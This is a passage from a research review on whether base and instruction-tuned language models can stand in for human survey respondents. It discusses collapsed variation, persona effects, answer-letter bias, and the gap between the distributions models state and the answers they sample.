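In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on "feeling thermometers", which ask people to rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. They built a persona from each of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, using age, race, income, party, ideology and other attributes, and collected about 30 sets of ratings per persona.

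ChatGPT's average ratings put the 11 groups in roughly the right order, and every average fell within one standard deviation of the human one, although that is a lenient test when human answers vary so much. Within each party, however, simulated Democrats were warmer toward liberals and colder toward conservatives than real Democrats were, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The errors were often 10 to 20 points.

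ChatGPT's answers also varied much too little. Among real partisans, the gap between warmth toward their own party and toward the other party averaged about 55 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. ChatGPT's average was about 60, with a standard deviation of only 16.1. A researcher who used the simulated data to plan a survey on whether this gap had grown since 2012 would conclude that 16 respondents were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change, but the number based on the human data is 129.

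The simulated data also misrepresented the relationships between attributes and attitudes. In regressions estimating how each attribute related to each rating, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the wrong sign. The coefficients for ideology matched the human data best, while those for attributes such as race, gender and income were much less accurate.

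These prompts began "You are a". When Bisbee and colleagues changed the wording to "I am a", ChatGPT exaggerated polarization less, although its average error grew. They cite earlier research showing that people also exaggerate polarization when they guess what others think. A second-person prompt may lead a model to guess in this way, and so may the instructions Grief-Albert's team gave their tuned models.

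*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) also found too little variation in models' answers on each topic, but a different pattern of errors in the averages. The models were strongly biased on each topic, and the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from one topic to the next. If this is right, a model doesn't stand in for any particular group, and a researcher can't correct its answers by shifting them all in one direction. The partisan exaggeration in Bisbee's data is more regular, perhaps because each persona stated a party and an ideology, and many of the questions were about parties and ideological groups.

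Newer models also show low variation. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated samples kept only about 24% of the human variance across World Values Survey questions, though they kept about 70% on homosexuality in Singapore, where the topic is controversial. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the simulated participants all gave the same answer to some questions. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that the models' answers on abortion and immigration were far more uniform within demographic subgroups than the human survey answers. In that study, the small Llama 8B model was often less accurate than the others but also less uniform, so variety alone is a poor sign of quality.

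Post-training doesn't explain every loss of variation, since any method that picks the likeliest answer for each person will lose variation. The best example comes from *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), which compared language models with a random forest, a conventional statistical model trained on data from the same population. The random forest scored 0.72 on a measure of preserved variation, while the language models scored 0.84 to 0.85. The random forest was better at predicting individual answers, by 6 percentage points.

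The overall spread of answers can also look adequate when there is too little variation within groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in the European Social Survey and split the variance of their answers into the part explained by the persona's attributes and the remainder. The table gives both parts as percentages of the total human variance. The figures in its last two columns are derived from the paper's results.

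| Source of answers | Accounted for by the persona | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 81% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 27% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 17% | 64% |

The total variation in Gemini's answers is close to the human total, but simulated people with different profiles differ too much, and those with the same profile differ too little. Repeated runs with the same persona don't fill this gap, because they added variation equal to only 12% of what profiles leave unexplained in human answers.

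### One uncertain person or many different people?

Varied answers don't prove that a simulated population contains different people, because they could also come from one uncertain respondent sampled many times. Someone with no fixed idea of the colour of "obligation", for example, might choose grey today and blue tomorrow.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated these possibilities by asking for each answer twice. Human participants had picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and then picked again in a second round. The models named colours for the same words, also twice, as 150 simulated people. For each word, the researchers compared the distance between one person's two colours with the average distance between different people's colours:

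score = |distance within a person − distance between people| / √2.

A score near zero means that two people differ from each other no more than one person differs from themselves, as if they were all copies of one person. Every model scored far below the human average of 15.82. At that average, colours from different people were typically about 22 units further apart than colours from the same person.

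In a second task, people and models answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. The researchers used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models scored well below both figures, and their disagreement generally didn't rise from animals to politicians as it did among people.

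The "aligned" models in this study were preference-tuned on human or AI feedback. They were generally less diverse than their "non-aligned" counterparts, though one pair, built on Gemma, was a partial exception. Preference tuning lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. These effects were statistically clear but small compared with the gap in diversity between the models and humans.

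Nearly all the non-aligned partners had already gone through instruction tuning. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both analyses. Their results are therefore evidence that preference tuning narrows a model that can already follow instructions, but they don't show whether base models are more diverse.

They also tried to increase diversity by raising the temperature, adding demographic personas, and putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question. The irrelevant text increased diversity the most. Because that text carries no information about any human population, a higher diversity score does not necessarily mean more realistic answers.

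### Many personas, few kinds of respondent

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed personas could produce a varied population. Eight tuned models received the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, nationality, politics and hobbies, and answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. Each completed questionnaire is a point in 44-dimensional space, so a population is a cloud of points. The human cloud came from the answers of 2,058 Americans.

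To measure coverage, the researchers drew a sphere around each human point, just large enough to reach a set number of its nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated person. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the models.

The second measure, uniformity, tests whether the points cluster, which coverage does not capture. It is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 for tight clusters. The human answers scored 0.57, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.91. The third measure, complexity, estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. It was about 14 for the human answers and between 4.6 and 7.3 for the same seven models.

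The results for the remaining model, MiniMax-M2-Her, which its developer trained for role-play, show why one score is not enough. Its answers were evenly scattered and varied in 22 directions, but its coverage was only 0.06, so the diverse population it produced hardly resembled the human one.

When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose slowly and stayed far below the human level. But the collapse depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, another role-play model, gave the neutral answer to 84% of the personality items, yet it used the widest range of answers of any model on a set of moral dilemmas.

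The study contains no base models, because the researchers judged that base models can't reliably follow an instruction to adopt a persona. They therefore call alignment a "plausible, though unproven" contributor to the collapse. They could test further training on models that developers had already tuned, and training these models to play characters did not undo the narrowing. Training Llama on literary characters cut its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and two stages of role-play training cut Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56 and then to 0.38.

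### When more detail brings personas closer

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that describing each persona more fully, a natural remedy, can backfire. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision-making style, background and further detail. At each stage they recorded the model's internal state as it answered questions about topics such as advertising and lifestyle, and measured the average distance between personas.

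As the descriptions became more specific, the distance fell by 59% in a tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, from 14.38 to 5.90, when it should have grown or at least held steady. It fell less in base models, by about 35% in the base version of that model and by 29% in the base version of a 90-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 55% in the tuned Llama. Post-training seems to amplify a tendency that base models already have. Longer prompts don't fully explain the drop, since describing the same attributes at greater length did not steadily reduce the distances.

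Distances between internal states don't measure differences in opinion, but simpler personas also did better when the researchers used groups of personas to predict whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement. Age-and-gender personas were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for profiles defined by experts.

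The choice of attributes mattered more than their number. Education worked well on OpinionQA, while political identity and income often made simulations worse when combined with other attributes. In Bisbee and colleagues' study, by contrast, almost all the gain in accuracy came from the political attributes, and prompts without them produced much larger errors in ratings of parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. A persona's party strongly predicts its feelings about Democrats and Republicans, but it is a much weaker predictor of most other attitudes.

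### Why group differences come out too small in some studies and too large in others

If a tuned model pushes every group toward its most popular answer, the loss of variation can exaggerate some group differences and erase others. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes. In the extreme case, the model puts them at 100% and 0%, and the distance between them grows from 0.20 to 1. If the true figures are 80% and 60%, the model puts both groups at 100%, and the distance shrinks from 0.20 to 0. Economic questions that divide the parties are likely to produce many exaggerated differences.

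The attribute's relevance to the question also matters. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, the attribute closest in meaning to a question tends to dominate the answer. Xiao and colleagues saw both extremes in the same model. Their personas included assigned levels of personality traits, and when Qwen3-32B answered questions about a trait, the personas assigned a high level and those assigned a low level ended up 13.7 standard deviations apart. Yet political ideology explained only 0.2% of the variance in that model's answers to the moral dilemmas. (The researchers had no human answers to the dilemmas, so the true figure is unknown.)

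The model greatly exaggerates the personality gap, though less than their comparison with ordinary human groups suggests. Those groups usually differ by less than 0.5 standard deviations, but they aren't sorted by the trait being measured. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of a population are about 4 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each third. The model's gap is more than three times that.

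How much a model exaggerates the difference between groups can depend on the unit of measurement. ChatGPT's partisan gap in warmth was only about 8% larger than the human gap when measured in points, but about twice as large when measured in standard deviations (3.7 against 1.8), because the simulated answers varied so little.

Studies also differ in how many attributes they give a persona and which groups they compare. Grief-Albert's team gave the model a single attribute, so the label "very conservative" was its only information about the person. Bhattacharyya and colleagues defined groups by up to four attributes and found that the distances between simulated groups correlated weakly at best with the distances between the human groups. The highest correlation they report is 0.30, for a base model on OpinionQA, and several are negative. However, they had selected pairs of groups that disagreed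 strongly, which narrows the range of human distances and makes a high correlation harder to obtain.

A label can also lead a model to assume something about a group that is only roughly true. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that models could use a country's name to move their answers toward that country's average, but a regional average calculated from survey data was more accurate. A tuned model that applies such an assumption to nearly every member of a group will make the group too uniform, even if the assumption is right. The base models in Grief-Albert's test had the opposite weakness. Their answers didn't change enough when the persona, which was one line in an interview transcript, changed.

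## Could the base models' advantage come from the way answers are measured?

A base model whose answers barely change with the persona may not be reproducing anyone's opinions. If it simply spreads its probability over whatever options the prompt contains, it will still score fairly well when the public is divided. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) makes the fullest case that this happens.

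### Favourite letters

They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people surveyed in 2019. The 43 models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included base models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 3, and tuned models such as Llama 3 Instruct and GPT-4. As in OpinionQA, the team read each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

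People split almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Base models' answers to the two questions had about the same entropy, which depended much more on the size of the model than on the question. This was largely because the models favoured particular answer letters. Every model favoured the letter A. The bias was strongest in the smallest models and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

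When the team replaced the label B with I, small base models favoured I instead, perhaps because "I" often begins English sentences. With labels such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions in the list grew.

Survey researchers deal with order effects by varying the order of the options and averaging the results, and the team did the same. In their example, the question about giving birth, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11 when "yes" is option A, which rescales to 88% "yes". When "no" is option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15, which rescales to 16% "yes". The average is 52%, so the model's answers reflect almost nothing except a bias toward option A.

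After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, whatever the model's size. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were generally more evenly spread than the census answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model can do badly on that last comparison and still be much more accurate than a uniform guess. Suppose 90% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" 65% of the time. The model is closer to a uniform guess (a distance of 0.15) than to the people (0.25), but the uniform guess is even further from the people (0.40). The finding is therefore damaging for the base models, whose answers were practically uniform, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 beats a uniform guess. Among the largest models, tuning moved the answers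 closer to the census, so the base models had no advantage on this test.

### How representative is a uniform guess?

Grief-Albert's team compared their models with a uniform guess for each group in the Pew economic survey. Converting the distances from that comparison to the OpinionQA scale shows how a uniform guess would score.

| Respondents | Wasserstein distance from a uniform guess | OpinionQA-style score |
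|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 0.547 | 0.818 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.744 |
| Democrats | 0.712 | 0.763 |
| Republicans | 0.503 | 0.832 |
| Very conservative | 0.498 | 0.834 |

A model with no information would appear to represent very conservative Americans much better than very liberal ones. The difference of 0.09 is larger than most differences between groups in the original OpinionQA results, and it arises only because very liberal people agreed with one another more on these questions.

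Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better models seemed to represent it. Santurkar's team had reported that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and that models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Within their demographic categories, the well-matched groups have the most evenly spread answers and the poorly matched groups have the least evenly spread. Three large tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, did not fit the pattern before the adjustment for order, but they closely resembled their base versions after it.

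The base models in OpinionQA scored between 0.804 and 0.814 with shuffled options, about what a uniform guess scores on the Pew economic survey. The two sets of questions differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but near-uniform answers would explain why models of such different sizes scored almost the same. OpenAI's tuned models scored lower, but this may only be because the measure penalizes a confident wrong answer more than an even spread. The finding that tuned models lean left does not depend on this score, because Aldahoul's team placed models by their most common answers.

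A better score would set a uniform guess at zero. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, did this for 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys and behavioural experiments:

score = 100 × (1 − TVD of the model / TVD of a uniform guess).

In practice they divided by the average for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are exactly uniform. They read base models' answers from the answer letters. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and the base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3, so large base models carry some information about people's answers even when read this way. A small base model, Gemma 3 4B, scored −0.65, almost exactly the score of a uniform guess.

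Across 13 matched pairs, the base models did better than the tuned models only on questions where people's answers were most evenly spread, with entropy above roughly 80% of the maximum. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which concentrates a model's answers. But a model that always gave every answer equal probability would also do best on those questions, so the result can't show that base models capture how people disagree. Hu and colleagues also asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the two kinds of model performed different tasks.

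### The letters misread tuned models too

The probabilities a tuned model assigns to answer letters can be a poor guide to what it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 OpinionQA questions to six tuned models, shuffling the options ten times, and compared each model's most probable letter with its written answer. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch.

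In all but one model, the written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. Including an example of the answer format made the problem worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, confirmed the problem with 32 million simulated responses from ten tuned models or settings. They varied the order of the options and whether they had letters, then checked how often a simulated person still gave the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the larger models scored 0.27 when their answers were read from the first token and 0.76 when they wrote freely and then classified their own text. Free text also brought groups' answers much closer to the human ones in two German election surveys, but not in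 the American one.

Asking a model to write its choice doesn't always remove order effects. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale shifted a small tuned model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers used answer letters for base models because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, these models follow instructions so poorly that their free completions are hard to interpret. But the letters may be a tiny part of what a base model would write. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) had to draw about 7,000 single tokens from the smallest Llama 2 base model to collect 50 valid letters. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 hides how rarely the model would produce a valid letter.

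### Reacting to a question as people do

Tjuatja's team were mainly interested in whether models react to changes in a question's wording and layout as people do. Researchers have documented for decades that such changes affect people's survey answers. A model could match people's answers to one version of a question and still react quite differently from people when the wording changes.

They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew items. In 747 pairs, the second version contained a change known to shift people's answers, such as a leading phrase ("Wouldn't you agree...") or an added "don't know" option. In the others, it contained typos or scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. They then collected 50 answers to each version from nine models. A model that behaved like a person would shift its answers in the known direction after the first kind of change but not after the second.

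No model did. The table shows the average shift, in percentage points, for the largest Llama 2 pair. Positive numbers are shifts in the same direction as people's.

| Change to the question | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Leading phrase that invites agreement | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Options in reverse order | 5.1 | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Middle option added or removed | 12.2 | 26.5 |
| "Don't know" option added | 2.4 | 1.6 |
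| "Forbid" in place of "allow" | −42.2 | 4.0 (not significant) |

The base model shifted in the human direction on four of the five changes, but shifted far in the opposite direction on "forbid". Solar, an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, shifted in the human direction on the same four and showed no significant change on "forbid". Across all three sizes of Llama 2, the base models shifted significantly in the human direction in 9 of 15 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 5. For the chat models, the counts were 5 and 2. The base models therefore responded to the changes more often, but not reliably more like humans. The chat models reacted more to the typos and scrambled letters. Where both kinds of model shifted significantly, the chat model's shift was larger in 21 of 27 comparisons and 68% larger on average.

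The study also computed each model's OpinionQA-style score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct scored almost the same, but adding or removing a middle option shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 25 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's by a statistically insignificant 2. A researcher pretesting a questionnaire needs to know how answers will change with the wording, and a good match on the original wording doesn't provide that information.

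The models behind these results answered with single letters, so some of the apparent order and wording effects may be a bias toward certain letters. The human comparison uses the directions of effects reported in earlier research, not new answers to the same questions.

### Does free text answer the objection?

Grief-Albert and colleagues collected free-text replies and sorted them afterwards, because a model that never sees the options can't favour a letter. They also tried answer letters on base and tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base models did better at every size, but the 14B base model was close to a uniform guess. In free text, the same model had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.457, compared with 0.582 for a uniform guess. A near-uniform result from answer letters therefore doesn't prove that a base model can do no better than a uniform guess.

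However, the free-text results depend on the measure. The base models beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons (three models under seven conditions) on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on TVD. By Grief-Albert and colleagues' figures, the tuned models won 8 comparisons on Wasserstein distance and none on TVD.

The results differ because only Wasserstein distance accounts for how far misplaced answers are from where they belong. Suppose people choose four ordered options in the proportions 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A model that answers 0.20, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05 has a TVD of 0.30, and so does a uniform guess. But the model misplaces 30% of the answers by one step, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.30, while the uniform guess misplaces 30% by an average of two and a half steps, which gives 0.75.

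So the base models usually put their answers in roughly the right part of the scale without matching the share of people who chose each option. Even this may overstate their ability, because on many questions a model could beat a uniform guess on Wasserstein distance just by avoiding the extreme options, and the study has no baseline that always favours the middle options.

The base models' wins on TVD were also uneven across groups. They won all six comparisons for Democrats and very liberal people, whose answers were the least evenly spread, and lost all six for Republicans and very conservative people. Their other five wins were by 0.023 or less. The base models rarely improved on a uniform guess where it was already fairly good.

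The distances between groups provide a better reply to the uniform-guess objection. A model that gave the same guess for every group, uniform or not, would put every pair of groups at a distance of zero. Sampling noise would add some distance, but that distance would not match how much the groups actually disagree. The base models ranked the pairs fairly well by how much the two groups disagreed, so their answers must have contained some information about the groups. How much information is less clear, because the 15 pairs come from only six groups, four of them political, and a model that captured only how left and right differ on economics might do nearly as well.

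### Sorting the replies

Free-text answers avoid letter preferences, but they rely on another language model to judge which option each reply matches. To check that model's labels, a member of the research team labelled 200 replies. The person and the model agreed on 74% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements were about whether a reply was usable. On the 146 replies that both assigned to an option, agreement was 81% and kappa was 0.72.

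Misplacing 19% of the replies can change a model's TVD by at most 0.19. The gaps between base and tuned models averaged between 0.12 and 0.20, so sorting errors could account for most or all of them, but only if nearly all the errors helped the base models or hurt the tuned ones. Random errors would spread answers out, making a tuned model that always gives the same reply look more varied than it is. They would make the base models look better only if the judge made more mistakes on the base models' messier text, and the published check doesn't report the two kinds of model separately. The repetition in the tuned models' replies doesn't depend on the judge, because the team measured it directly from the words.

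Discarding replies could also change the measured distribution of opinions, if replies expressing some opinions are harder to sort. On average, the judge could use between 79% and 87% of each base model's replies, and as few as 75% for one model answering as a Protestant. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) was stricter with base models, which often listed several options instead of choosing one. Its researchers decided that turning such text into a numerical answer would require too much interpretation.

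### Prompts, temperature and old surveys

The most serious remaining problem is that only the tuned models received an instruction in a chat format. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates, the fixed markers that divide a conversation into turns, make tuned models' output less diverse than a plain prompt does. Some of the narrowness that Grief-Albert's team attributed to post-training may therefore come from the format. Their study didn't test this by giving the tuned models the same transcript as the base models, though researchers have run controls for prompt format in strategic games. The format seems to matter little, at least when models answer by choosing a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo's team tried eight prompt styles on the open models, including an interview and a chat, and found much the same pattern.

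Sampling temperature is less of a concern because the high setting should have helped the tuned models, although it has little effect when a model is very confident. If a model gives one option 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the 99% only to about 96%. Ahnert and colleagues also found no clear pattern when they compared the models' default temperatures with always choosing the most likely token.

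The Pew survey dates from September 2019, and the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025. If opinion on economic inequality changed in between, every model's measured error is somewhat inaccurate, and so is its margin over a uniform guess. The ranking of the base and tuned models within each pair should hold unless post-training also changes which period's opinions a model reproduces.

A model may also have seen the survey results during training. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) acknowledges that it can't rule this out for GPT-4o mini, whose training data are undisclosed. Hu and colleagues consider large-scale memorization unlikely, since most of their data are in specialized files in academic archives and even the best models scored only about 60 out of 100 on OpinionQA. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions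 of support for climate action* (2026) similarly argues that a model that remembered the published figures should reproduce them almost exactly.

The cleanest check for leakage is a survey that took place after training. Ahnert and colleagues included one on the 2025 German election, whose results were unlikely to be in their models' training data, and letter-based methods did badly there too. Leakage casts less doubt on the comparison between base and tuned models than on the tuned models' success at estimation. Both versions of a model share the same main training corpus, and a remembered table of percentages is more useful for stating percentages than for replying as one participant.

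### What remains of the advantage

Base models' higher scores with answer letters are weak evidence that they represent public opinion, because a uniform guess can score about as well. Their advantage in free text is better supported, but it was tested on only three pairs of models and one economic survey. In that test, the base models' replies were more varied than the tuned models', closer to the human answers, and better at following the differences between groups. Their shares for each option were still often no more accurate than a uniform guess. It will remain uncertain how much of the gap comes from post-training itself until someone repeats the test with the same prompt for both kinds of model.

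## Can a tuned model describe disagreement that it fails to reproduce?

In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, the tuned Qwen model's error was more than twice as large when it answered as members of a group as when it stated the group's percentages. The base version did about equally well at both. The tuned model evidently had fairly accurate information about how people disagree, but its simulated answers reflected little of it.

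### Stating percentages, listing answers, choosing a letter

Meister and colleagues had already measured this gap on three sets of questions. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, chosen for disagreement between countries. They created the third set, which was outside politics and culture, by asking 346 people to read summaries of books from a New York Times list of 235 and rate how likely they would be to read each book. Each person rated 26 books.

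Two kinds of prompt steered the models toward a group. A persona prompt asked for an answer from, say, a group of Democrats. A few-shot prompt added the group's true answer distributions for the five most similar questions. The table shows the average TVD across both kinds of prompt and all three sets of questions.

| Tuned model | Stated percentages | Row of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
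| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| *Uniform guess* | *0.363* | | |

Every model did best when it stated percentages. Writing out 30 answers instead raised the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 44% for Claude Opus, although Opus was the best of the five at stating percentages. The letter probabilities were less accurate than a uniform guess for all three models that provided them.

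The few-shot examples improved the rows of answers for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a researcher who already has survey data on similar questions should include examples from it in the prompt. Steering was harder for the books than for OpinionQA, whose questions are directly about political and social values.

Meister's team also paid people to estimate the percentages for the two American sets of questions, and these estimates had an average TVD of 0.250. Four of the five models did better, with GPT-4 the best at 0.204. The team did not find this very encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing what the other party thinks, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

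### Asked for 70%, given 100%

A model might produce the wrong distribution because its estimate of public opinion is wrong. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ruled out this explanation by putting the distribution in the prompt. They told GPT-4o, a tuned OpenAI model, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time.

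In another test, the model had to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It answered 1 in all 200 calls, so it avoided 2, 3 and 4 but never gave 5.

GPT-4o described the distributions accurately. When the researchers asked for a list of 20 answers or a set of percentages, its output was within a TVD of 0.05 of the target on all five tasks they tried. The prompt already contained the percentages, so the model only had to copy them or count out matching answers. This shows that GPT-4o could interpret the instruction, but not that it could estimate opinion without being given the percentages.

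Changing the prompt barely helped. Across eight prompts that asked for a single answer per call, the average TVD stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. One of these prompts described how biased the model's earlier answers had been, and another gave 20 examples in the right proportions.

Under one of these prompts, the model had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer, with any number up to 0.70 meaning A. The model followed the procedure correctly, but its "random" numbers for this task all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. GPT-4o is also predictable when it has no distribution to imitate. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. With 42 ruled out, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

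The lists avoid this problem because the model does not draw their entries independently. Jang and colleagues compared ten lists for each task and found that the entries came in almost the same order. The model seems to write a sequence that fits the target. When the list had only one answer, the model failed as badly as before.

For the same reason, Meister's rows of 30 answers are probably closer to descriptions than to samples. If so, the 9% to 44% penalty understates the problem for a researcher who simulates one respondent per call.

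### Why a higher temperature doesn't repair it

Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score called a logit. The sampling temperature T divides these scores, so the odds between two answers are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(gap / T),

where the gap is the difference between their logits, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For the 70/30 request, GPT-4o's gap was 14.75 nats. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favour of A are about 2.5 million to one. At 2, the highest setting that OpenAI allows, they are still about 1,600 to one. To bring them down to 70 to 30, the temperature would have to be about 17.

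Someone running an open model could choose such a setting, but the temperature affects every token in the vocabulary. The model would normally practically never produce a token 30 nats below A, but at a temperature of 17 that token would be about a sixth as likely as A. With tens of thousands of such tokens in the vocabulary, most replies would be nonsense.

Allowing only A and B as answers would prevent this, but the researcher would still need a different temperature for each question and would have to know the right distribution to find it. Jang and colleagues calculate that the temperature would have to be about 56 for one target with five options.

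Rescaling can still reduce the average error. When Meister and colleagues applied a temperature to the letter probabilities, GPT-4's TVD fell from 0.550 to 0.273, though Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. Even GPT-4's rescaled probabilities were less accurate than the percentages it generated as text.

The instruction to answer 70/30 also widened the gap between A and B, which was 6.50 nats without it. Jang's team conclude that the model treats the instruction as pointing to one correct answer, which fits the result of swapping the percentages.

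### The same failure on survey questions

Jang and colleagues then had GPT-4o supply the distribution itself for 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. It answered each question once as each of 100 personas, which specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a separate call with no persona, it stated the percentages for the whole population. The pooled persona answers had an average TVD of 0.46 from the Pew results, compared with 0.22 for the stated percentages. A uniform guess averaged 0.363 on Meister's questions, so the pooled answers may well have been further from the Pew results than a uniform guess.

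To see how much a single persona's answers varied, the team ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57 of them, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80, the most common answer came up more than 90% of the time.

A profile of six attributes fits many people who disagree with one another, so a single fixed answer for each profile leaves out their disagreement. Repetition isn't necessarily wrong when a persona represents one person, because a real person asked the same question 50 times would mostly give the same answer.

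The personas might also have been the wrong mix of people for some questions. The team checked this by sampling 100 people who had actually answered each question and building the personas from their attributes. The TVD was 0.484, which was not significantly different from before.

On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate, they still had a lower TVD than the pooled personas (0.339 compared with 0.494), so the advantage of stating percentages does not seem limited to questions where the model is most accurate. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also did better by stating percentages, with TVDs of 0.240 to 0.293 compared with 0.436 to 0.525 for their pooled personas.

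These results concern tuned models. In all three families that Jang's team compared, the base versions were better than the tuned ones at producing a requested distribution, but they were still imperfect.

### How far to trust a stated distribution

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared the two approaches outside the Western populations that most studies use. Özkan made a character card for each of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, with the person's background and some of their answers. In four scenarios, a tuned Qwen model chose one option as each of 40 characters, and separately predicted how the whole population would divide among the options.

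On average, the most popular option received 36% in the stated distributions and 69% in the characters' pooled answers. The average TVD between the two was 0.44. There were no human answers to the scenarios, so these results can't show which method is closer to Turkish opinion.

The characters' excessive agreement was worst in scenarios with one obviously sensible answer. It was also severe on many questions of taste, including one about food where almost every character made the same choice.

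For survey questions, Özkan did have human answers to compare against. Asking the models to state the whole distribution of answers lowered the total variation distance (TVD) by 0.07 to 0.10 in three model families. However, the models went from understating disagreement to overstating it. The standard deviation of their simulated answers had been 40% to 56% of the human figure, while that of their stated distributions was 126% to 137%.

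Spreading the percentages too evenly can itself lower the TVD, so the improvement doesn't prove that the models had accurate information about the population.

A model may also state an accurate distribution because it remembers the published figures. Özkan asked a model for the result of a past national election. The stated vote shares had a TVD of only 0.051 from the official result, which was public before the model's training ended. The characters' pooled votes gave the largest party 88.0% instead of 42.6%. Özkan regards the accurate answer as recall and the inaccurate one as collapse, and counts neither as simulation.

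The evidence of real knowledge was weaker for subgroups. The Qwen model's predictions for particular groups were worse than using its national predictions for every group. Özkan also changed details in the prompt to test whether the predicted opinions would respond sensibly. A relevant change moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. A large response to a new condition therefore doesn't show that the model has reasoned about it.

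Recall is harmless if the researcher only wants a published figure. It doesn't help with questions nobody has asked before, where a simulated survey would be most useful.

### Tuned models lead on SimBench

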